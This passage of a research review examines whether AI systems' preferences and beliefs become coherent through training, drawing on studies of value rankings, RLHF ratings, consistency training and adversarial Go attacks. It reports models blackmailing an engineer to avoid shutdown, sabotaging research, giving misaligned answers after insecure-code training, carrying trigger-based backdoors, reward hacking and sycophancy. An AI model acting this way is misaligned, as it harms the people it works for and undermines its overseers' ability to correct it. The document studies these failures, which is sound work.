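| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

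Reasoning helped five of the six models, and with it the smallest GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest one did without it. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where they passed about 40% of tests, and best on protecting lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements among the people who wrote their training text, in which case some of the inconsistency comes from learning that text well.

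### The same choice in a different job

Rewording a question leaves the task the same, but people use one model for many tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, framed as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. These tasks are like the harbour and the town in the coffee example, because training rewards good essays and good posts separately and rarely checks that they agree.

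The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But about 61% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two tasks. The ratio between two outcomes' utilities also shifted, and for the typical pair the largest ratio was about two and a half times the smallest. These ratios become very unstable when one outcome is nearly neutral, so the extreme cases mean little. If a hospital used a model that valued a life at $1 million in one kind of document and $2 million in another, it could waste money and lives just as Yudkowsky's administrator does.

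In a second experiment, the five models compared countries. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of tests, while rewording produced them in 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. Even answers about which countries are more democratic or have higher life expectancy depended on the task in 31% of tests. A country's life expectancy is the same whether the model is writing an essay or a Reddit post, so the stated beliefs conflict.

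It is less clear whether the model itself is incoherent. It might be predicting what a typical Reddit user would write, which would be consistent with a single aim of helping the user. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to distinguish a change in the model's preferences from one in its prediction of what the user wants.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings influence anything besides answers to ranking questions. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical failure reports for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality.

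Other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models that wrote the entries to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they hadn't already been doing their best. They also wrote worse entries when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring consequences.

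An agent that cared about the higher-ranked outcome and believed the offer would have tried harder for it. But a model may well doubt that an anonymous sponsor will save anyone, or think it wrong to work harder for one nationality than another. The rankings do carry over to some other questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models which painting they would save from a fire, without listing the options, the largest models named their highest-ranked painting more than 60% of the time. We therefore face a version of Ngo's problem, that we can't say whether an agent's preferences conflict until we know which of its behaviours express preferences.

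### Prices and choices that disagree

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested six models for something like preference reversal. They gave the models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

Suppose a model says that a person would pay up to $260 for one room and $210 for another, and the rooms cost $200 and $160. The first room is the better deal by $10, since it is worth $60 more than it costs and the second only $50 more. Someone then shows the model both offers and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. The model should answer that the price must fall by $10. If it answers that the price could rise by $15, it has reversed its preference.

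Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation wouldn't count as conflict. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed significantly in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. The number of cases in which the disagreement clearly reversed which offer was better ranged from one (GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6) to six (Claude Opus 4.8). Even the best single set of values differed from the models' average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

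These conflicts are probably untested in the sense used here. Training may reward a travel assistant for a sensible recommendation or a plausible estimate, but a grader who sees only one of them can't notice that they disagree. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the conflicts concern their beliefs about a customer. Ford and colleagues also asked every question in a new conversation, and a model that could see its earlier prices might have made its answers agree.

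### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

For Hägele and colleagues, consistency means making the same error on every attempt at a task. Their error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance rather than bias:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The tests included science questions and software bugs to fix. Developers train models on similar tasks, so either kind of error would normally lose reward.

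The share of error due to variance was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions explain only part of this. When Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into longer and shorter halves, variance made up more of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance.

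They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure is a share, though, which makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. Suppose two programs estimate the value of a tin of coffee that is worth $12:

| | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
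|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | $14.00 | $1.00 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Second program | $12.10 | $0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 96% |

The second program has less bias and less variance, but its error-incoherence is almost five times as high. Error-incoherence can therefore rise with model size just because larger models have lost most of their bias.

Critics also object that variance isn't incoherence in the decision-theoretic sense, since the taxi traveller is incoherent despite repeating the same loop every time. They make a similar complaint about a survey that Hägele and colleagues cite, in which people judged more intelligent animals, machines and organizations to be less coherent. They say the survey's questions didn't distinguish having a single simple goal from not undermining oneself. A thermostat has one goal and a large company has hundreds, but the company isn't necessarily undoing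 its own work.

The results are still relevant to predicting how AI systems will fail. Averaging several answers reduced variance as statistical theory predicts, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts. The results provide little evidence about incoherence that training doesn't test, because the errors occurred on the kind of task that training scores.

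### Forecasts that don't fit together

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests AI forecasts for the kind of inconsistency that exposed the bookmaker to a sure loss on rain and a late train. It asks a model for the probability of one event, of a second event if the first happens, and of both. It then looks for a consistent set of probabilities that would score better whatever happens, and measures the inconsistency by how much better they score.

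Suppose a model gives the bookmaker's probabilities, 60% for rain, 70% for a late train if it rains, and 20% for both. The test replaces them with about 52%, 58% and 30%. The table multiplies together the probabilities that each set gave to what actually happened. (If the day stays dry, nobody scores the question about trains in the rain.)

| What happens | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, train late | 0.084 | 0.089 |
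| Rain, train on time | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| No rain | 0.320 | 0.339 |

The corrected product is about 6% higher in every row, so the original forecasts are incoherent. In the paper, forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate. Better knowledge of the world could improve both consistency and accuracy, so this doesn't show that becoming consistent made them accurate.

Training to predict text uses the same kind of score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Conflicts between a model's next-word probabilities therefore lower its score wherever the relevant passages appear in training. But the percentages a model writes when asked for forecasts are a different output, and predicting text well doesn't guarantee that they are consistent with each other.

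### The reversal curse

The best-known gap in the beliefs of language models is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then name Hawthorne's piece, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

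This is unusually clear evidence that a conflict can survive when training doesn't penalize it. Because the facts were invented, Berglund and colleagues knew the models had been trained on them in only one direction. A model has conflicting beliefs if it is nearly certain that Hawthorne composed the piece but gives his name almost no probability when asked for its composer. A person who had only forgotten the name would not have conflicting beliefs.

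How well a model can reverse a fact depends on how it gets the fact. Berglund and colleagues' models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that newer models reverse facts much better from a prompt than from additional training, and found that adding the models' own inferences to the training data helped. LLaDA, a 2025 model that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, could supply the previous line of a poem nearly as well as the next one, whereas GPT-4o was much worse at the previous line. LLaDA's training scores predictions in both directions, so it penalizes failures to reverse that ordinary left-to-right training doesn't test. When asked to name a parent's famous child, a model that reasons before answering can sometimes succeed by listing celebrities and recalling their parents, which uses each fact in the direction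 the model learned it.

### When the training signal is inconsistent

Developers often train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model gets reward for answers the reward model scores highly. If the ratings conflict, the language model can get less reward for answering consistently than for answering inconsistently.

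Suppose raters prefer a cautious answer when a question uses plain words and a direct answer when the same question uses technical terms:

| | Cautious answer | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 70 | 60 |
| Technical wording | 50 | 65 |

If both wordings are equally common, a model that is always cautious averages 60, one that is always direct averages 62.5, and one that changes its answer with the wording averages 67.5. Training would favour the inconsistent model, and more training would only make it change its answer more reliably.

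Real ratings contain conflicts of this kind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of human ratings on scales of up to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the same person rated two equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in about one in six cases.

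Random conflicts would mostly cancel out over many ratings, but these may not, because the less consistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing those raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

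A reward model usually gives each answer a single score, so it can't have circular preferences among several answers to one prompt. But its preferences can conflict when the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model correctly prefers the answer that California grows the most peaches of any US state to the answer that Georgia does. Adding a random trigger word to the question reverses this preference, but only because someone had planted that weakness in the model's training data. Rewording both answers can reverse a preference without any such tampering, and so can adding a warning to the better answer and describing the worse one as helpful and safe.

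The researchers kept editing texts until they found a rewording that caused a reversal, so these examples don't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect. A warning label also gives a reader some reason to distrust an answer. But a language model in training also tries many answers and repeats those that score well, so it may find and learn to use the same weaknesses. The researchers could prevent many of the reversals by suppressing or correcting for the internal features that the altered texts activated, without retraining the reward model.

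## When training corrects an AI in one setting, does the correction spread?

When developers find a fault in a language model, they usually train it on examples of the situation where the fault appeared. They can't do this for every situation in which the model will be used, so they rely on the correction spreading. Since 2025, several groups have tested how far it spreads by training models in one kind of situation and measuring their behavior in others. Most of this work concerns good conduct or goals, which differ from coherence because a model that would blackmail anyone at any opportunity is still consistent.

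But a correction that fails to spread can create an incoherence. Suppose the coffee program starts out valuing a tin at $15 in both markets, which is too high but consistent. Its developers train it at the harbour until it values a tin at $12 there, the right price. If the correction spreads to the town, the program will value a tin at $12 in both markets. Otherwise, it will buy a tin in town for $14 and sell one at the harbour for $13, losing a dollar each time. So experiments on conduct are relevant to coherence, even though they rarely measure it.

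### Refusing blackmail and advising against it

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in fictional scenarios. In one, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its three tests gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model took these opportunities 22% of the time.

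They began with the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Next they had the model write its responses under extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses contained much more explicit reasoning about ethics. In a third set of examples, the model faced no dilemma at all. A user did, such as someone who could reach a reasonable goal by getting around a rule, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The table measures the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

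| Extra training | Tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The two models that did best here had similar results, but they differed in an automated audit that looked for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, whereas training on scenarios like the tests hadn't reduced misbehaviour there. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The controlled comparison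 is better evidence, because the two released models differ in many other ways.

Training on advice alone wasn't enough, however. Claude had produced the advice by rewriting each draft to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the resulting model took the bait 19% of the time, hardly less than before.

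Training models on both documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The advice experiment comes closest to testing coherence, because a model that tells users not to break rules and then breaks them itself is acting against its own stated standard. Training scored only the advice, but the model's own conduct improved to match. Kutasov and colleagues didn't check whether the model's advice and conduct conflicted before training, so we can't tell whether training removed a conflict or improved two things that were equally bad.

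The researchers did find conflicts between contexts. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, and the researchers think that in an unfamiliar scenario it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from human writing, including science fiction. After training on the constitution, models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, although "you" referred to Claude. Their answers depended on the name used for the AI, much as the coffee program's prices depended on the name used for the market.

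Anthropic's later experience seems less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but Lindsey leads research on how these models work inside, so it is a reason not to treat the success of the advice data as typical.

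Corrections often do spread to settings similar to the one used in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method was aimed at one fault, and these tests measured only that fault, so they don't show whether correcting one fault also corrects others.

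### Rewarding good behaviour in one field

OpenAI found that good conduct can spread much further. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. The conversations called for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. In one, a user wants to update the software on 620 working warehouse robots 50 minutes before an important visit, to make their lights look brighter. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

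They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The first trained on OpenAI's standard RL tasks, and the second on the same tasks with 5% replaced by the new conversations. They compared the two on 53 tests not used in training, covering topics such as deception, cheating on programming tasks and mental-health advice. The second model did better on 44 of the tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

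In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. One of these tests used programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

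The researchers checked several less interesting explanations for the gains. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, the gains disappeared, so the reward must have caused them. The model could also have become more cautious. It did refuse more often than the baseline, on 24% of questions in the alignment tests compared with 13%, and on 2.7% of everyday requests compared with 1.5%. But on questions that both models answered, it still did better in 19 of 20 tests. The model could also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the tests used material from real users, and it did better on 14 of those, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

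The tests may have more in common than their subjects suggest, because admitting that a medical claim has no source and admitting that a program doesn't work both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits account for much of a model's conduct. Their survey of OpenAI's models only modestly supports the hypothesis. The average correlation between alignment tests was 0.11, which is small but more than chance would produce. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same models did best on every test.

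RL changed behaviour that it never scored, as it did in the models that learned to follow hints when training rewarded only correct arithmetic. But this doesn't show that training made the model's choices more consistent, because the tests measured each kind of conduct separately. Suppose a model is honest in 60% of medical conversations and 14% of programming tasks, and training raises these to 90% and 40%. The model is now more honest in both settings, but the gap between them has grown from 46 to 50 percentage points.

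Training on health carried over to programming, but training on blackmail scenarios barely carried over to other misconduct. This may be because health, though a narrow subject, requires a model to do different things in different conversations, such as admit a mistake, warn a patient about stopping a drug or say that it doesn't know. The blackmail scenarios varied in their details but always taught the model to pass up an opportunity for misconduct. The training method doesn't seem to explain the difference. Anthropic's experiments mostly had the model imitate written examples, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same scenarios in RL.

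### When the broad lesson is easier to learn

Bad conduct can spread too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It gave dangerous advice and wrote that AIs should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

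Whether the training affected behavior in other settings depended on what the code implied about its author. In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same code, and the trained model behaved normally elsewhere.

Samuel Marks and colleagues have proposed an account that fits this. A model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes some of them more prominent. An example then has more influence if it distinguishes one character from another. Suppose a model initially gives a careful assistant a probability of 99% and a malicious one 1%. The careful assistant would write code with a security hole 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. If training works like Bayesian reasoning, one example of code with a security hole multiplies the odds of the malicious character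 by 50, from 1:99 to 50:99, which is a probability of about 34%. A second example raises the probability to about 96%.

The same reasoning may explain why training on refusals taught Claude so little. A principled assistant would refuse to blackmail the engineer, but so would one that recognized a familiar trap or one that wanted to please its grader. If all three always refuse, even 10,000 refusals don't change how likely each is relative to the others. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong raises the odds of the principled assistant relative to the other two. This account is only a possibility, because nobody has measured these odds inside Claude.

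What a model learns from training examples also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how their developers intended them to behave, then trained them to imitate identical examples of good behaviour. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from the same examples.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later investigated why the lesson spreads. They trained a model on bad medical advice and tried to make it give bad advice only about medicine, which would have satisfied the training just as well. To do so, they had to add a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. For the same amount of change to the network, the broad solution that appeared without the penalty fitted the bad advice better than this narrow one, and random disturbances weakened it less. When they removed the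 penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted towards the broad solution.

This is some of the best evidence that general solutions are easier to learn than conditional ones. Training didn't test the model on other subjects, so it should have been able to learn to give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else. That conditional behavior was harder to learn, perhaps because the model had to learn both how to give bad advice and when not to.

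However, a general solution that is easy to learn needn't be coherent. Betley and colleagues' model still gave ordinary answers to most of the selected questions, so training had turned a consistently well-behaved model into one that sometimes behaved terribly. They also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its misbehaviour spread to many subjects but appeared only with the trigger. What a model learns can therefore apply across subjects and still depend on an arbitrary feature of the context.

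Earlier training may limit the spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave bad medical advice to two models, one with beneficial-trait training and one with no RL. On three tests of general conduct, scored from 0 to 1, the first model's scores fell by 0.07 to 0.16 and the second's by 0.27 to 0.46. This comparison can't show that the beneficial traits protected the model, because RL of any kind might make existing behavior harder to change.

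### Which part of a goal carries over

Brown and Young (2026) measured coherence directly in a simpler experiment, described in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small networks to find an object in a maze. In training, a network might see only red crosses. It was rewarded for reaching one and penalized slightly for each step. Twelve networks each learned one goal, and 96 learned one goal and then a second.

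Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the network reached first. Four colours and six shapes, some new to every network, gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each network 100 times on each pair. The networks in this part of the study had never had to choose between two objects, so nothing in their training required their choices to be consistent.

To find out whether they were, Brown and Young used the kind of test that Mazeika and colleagues used on language models. They used three-quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, then predicted the rest from the scores. For 90% of those pairs, they correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often.

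By that measure, the networks were fairly coherent in situations that training had never penalized, as people who expect general consistency would predict. But Brown and Young don't report how consistent the networks were before training, so the result doesn't show that training removed any incoherence. The consistency could also come from the shapes and colours that the objects share. If a network favours crosses and, less strongly, red things, those two preferences are enough to make it rank all 24 objects fairly consistently, much as having one score for each good kept the agent from having circular preferences.

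The reward also did not determine which features the networks would consistently prefer. A network that has found only red crosses could have learned to look for crosses or for red things. Both goals earn the same reward in training but lead to different choices between a blue cross and a red ring. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted networks most strongly. Earlier research had found a similar preference for shape in networks of this type, so the preference probably comes from their inductive bias.

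Training history also mattered. Networks that learned a second goal remained attracted to features of the first, even when the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the networks came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Suppose a network learns to find red crosses and then red rings. It can already find the rings by looking for red, so it gains little by learning to value rings. If it learns the goals in the opposite order, it may end up valuing rings more than crosses. Brown and Young built a simple model of this process, in which a few quantities change during training according to what would earn reward. With this model, they could predict much of a network's later behaviour from its training history.

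So two networks can earn the same rewards, be about equally coherent and pursue different objects in a new maze.

### Penalizing disagreement itself

Developers can also target inconsistency directly with consistency training, which penalizes a model for responding differently to related inputs, such as the same question with and without a hint. Developers usually don't need to know the right answer, because the model's own response to one input serves as the target for the other.

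Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, penalized one inconsistency and looked for others, much as economists used money pumps to look for rationality spillovers. In training, some multiple-choice questions came with an argument for a wrong answer. The models then answered harder questions with that cue or one of five others, such as a user's suggestion or worked examples with wrong answers.

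The standard method trains the model to give the same response when a question includes the cue as it gave without the cue. This made both of the models tested less likely to be swayed by the cue used in training. The improvement carried over to the other cues on average for Llama 3.1 8B but not for GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B became easier to sway with the one cue that came up over several turns of conversation.

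The standard method also had a side effect. When a cue did change a model's answer, the model was less likely to mention the cue in its reasoning. The responses it copied came from questions without cues, so they never mentioned any. Imran and colleagues therefore tried a method that compares only how often the model picks the wrong answer suggested by the cue. Suppose it does so 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. The reward for each response is

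−(0.40 − 0.05) × (f − 0.40),

where f is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14, whatever the model writes about the cue. With this method, both models became harder to sway with the untested cues on average, and they mostly continued to mention the cues that influenced them.

This is more direct evidence against the strong reading than the studies of conduct, because penalizing one inconsistency reduced others that training didn't cover. But the inconsistencies were similar, since all six cues push a model towards a wrong answer. The model may have learned to rely less on hints in general, just as people in the market experiments may have learned only to ask lower prices for long shots.

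Imran and colleagues chose the question without the cue as the standard, and ordinary models answer such questions fairly honestly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried the method on models that already had a fault. They deliberately gave each of 108 models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was reward hacking, which here means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Another was sycophancy, in which the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a sum. The table shows how often each fault became less common:

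| Fault | Training runs | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in reviews | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Suppose a simplified method trains the model to give whichever answer it already gives most often. On a programming task, the model cheats 60% of the time, using six different methods 10% of the time each. It writes the same honest program the other 40% of the time. The honest program is the most common answer, so training makes the model write it every time. When a user proposes a wrong answer to a sum, the model agrees 60% of the time, always in much the same words. Agreement is now the most common answer,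 so training makes the model accept the wrong answer every time.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms. Africa and Mani also compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison measures the difference between two models, which isn't quite the same as instability within one.

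In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained models on their own answers without comparing or selecting any. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, while sycophancy hardly changed. So consistency may explain little of the drop in reward hacking, although selecting among answers does seem to have increased sycophancy. In a smaller set of runs on the largest models, reward hacking increased. Sycophancy increased much less in models that had already been through RLHF, probably because they had more honest answers to agree with.

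Making a model's answers agree can also make them more accurate. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse methods that look for the set of answers a model finds most predictable when taken together. Some of these methods have matched the results of training on correct answers, without being told which answers were correct. Suppose a model answers that 91 is prime when asked only about that, but answers in another conversation that 91 is 7 times 13. If the model is more confident in the multiplication, the most predictable set of answers keeps it and drops the contradictory claim that 91 is prime.

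Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this is the best method of its kind for learning from a few correct answers and many unanswered questions. The method relies on the model having learned enough about the world that true answers support each other better than false ones do. That is plausible for arithmetic, where a mistake conflicts with many facts the model knows. It is less plausible for flattery in a model that already flatters nearly everyone, because an honest answer would conflict with most of its other answers.

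## Do exploitation and self-correction remove what training leaves?

The argument that unpenalized incoherences persist holds only if nothing repairs them after training. But others who deal with the agent may profit from its incoherences, or the agent may discover them itself, and either could lead to their removal.

### Opponents look for what training missed

If the coffee program could trade in both markets on only one training day in a million, its two prices cost it almost nothing during training. A trader who learns those prices can get it to trade in both markets every day. He sells the program tins at the harbour for $14, buys tins from it in town for $11, and keeps $3 on each.

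*Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, generalizes this. It imagines a population of simple creatures with random reflexes, some of which turn situation A into B, B into C and C back into A. Creatures without such cycles reach good situations more reliably, so selection favours them even in a lifeless environment. A lifeless environment contains traps only by chance, but once coherent agents are common, they seek out incoherent ones as a resource. The essay adds that AI models mostly train alone, so they face less of this pressure.

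A commenter objects that coherence can slow an agent down. Suppose two agents race to finish a task. The coherent one takes a minute per step, while its rival takes 0.99 minutes but has a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake at each step. Over 68 steps, the rival avoids every mistake with probability 0.99^68, or 50.5%, so it wins slightly more often than it loses. It does worse on longer tasks, or if the coherent agent can provoke its mistakes.

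An exploiter also has costs. By the measure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a market with a $1 subsidy that used the bookmaker's forecasts about rain and trains as its prices would offer a guaranteed profit of about 6 cents. Someone who had to pay 10 cents in fees would have no reason to exploit the forecasts.

Even successful exploitation removes an incoherence only if the losses lead to a change. For example, the coffee program might go bankrupt, or its owner might notice the losses and correct its prices. The trader wants to avoid both outcomes, so he may take $3 a day when he could take $60.

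### The strategies that beat a superhuman Go program

The best-documented case of an opponent finding a weakness that training missed comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. By 2022, KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, was far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but couldn't see inside the network.

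The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

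Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses, but a deliberate search found the ring attack with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Such rings are rare when the program plays against itself, so training had hardly tested its handling of them.

KataGo's developers then began a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against one new version, but after further training it won 47% against the same network, even with much more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers:

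| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | A new trick, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| More practice, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against improving attackers | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

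After nine rounds, the program could beat most of the earlier attackers, so exploitation led to real repairs. But the repairs were narrow, and small changes to the ring, which make little difference to a human player, were enough to defeat the program again. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because an opponent that plays the same way never exposes the program's weaknesses.

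Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later combined two types of network and cut the estimated chance of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the original attacker, and a new attacker trained against their network might succeed more often.

### Was KataGo incoherent or just wrong?

KataGo's flaw is mainly an error. The program plays to win and wrongly calculates that it is winning, so no preferences conflict. The match results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the attacker, but no player's own preferences are circular.

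KataGo's evaluations do conflict with each other, however. In a typical loss, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until about a move before the capture, when the estimate suddenly became very low. Suppose it estimates 99% just before the attacker's move and 5% just after. The attacker was free to make that move, so the first estimate should have been no higher than 5%. The two estimates break the kind of constraint that links a good planner's stored values. Because the rules of Go settle who has won at the end, any wrong evaluation must break such a constraint somewhere between that position and the end of the game.

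So the Go case is only partial evidence about incoherence, though it does show how an opponent can find a flaw that training rarely tested. It also casts some doubt on Yudkowsky's premise that a small amount of computation can find any incoherence that people can predict. Go players can now predict this one, yet KataGo misses it after examining millions of positions. But his argument concerns much more general agents, and KataGo can't analyze why it keeps losing the same way.

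Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a clearer incoherence in chess, where a strong engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations to two boards that were equivalent under the rules. At least one evaluation must be wrong, and we can see the conflict without knowing which. They also found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, which can't happen.

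### Competition can protect incoherent traders

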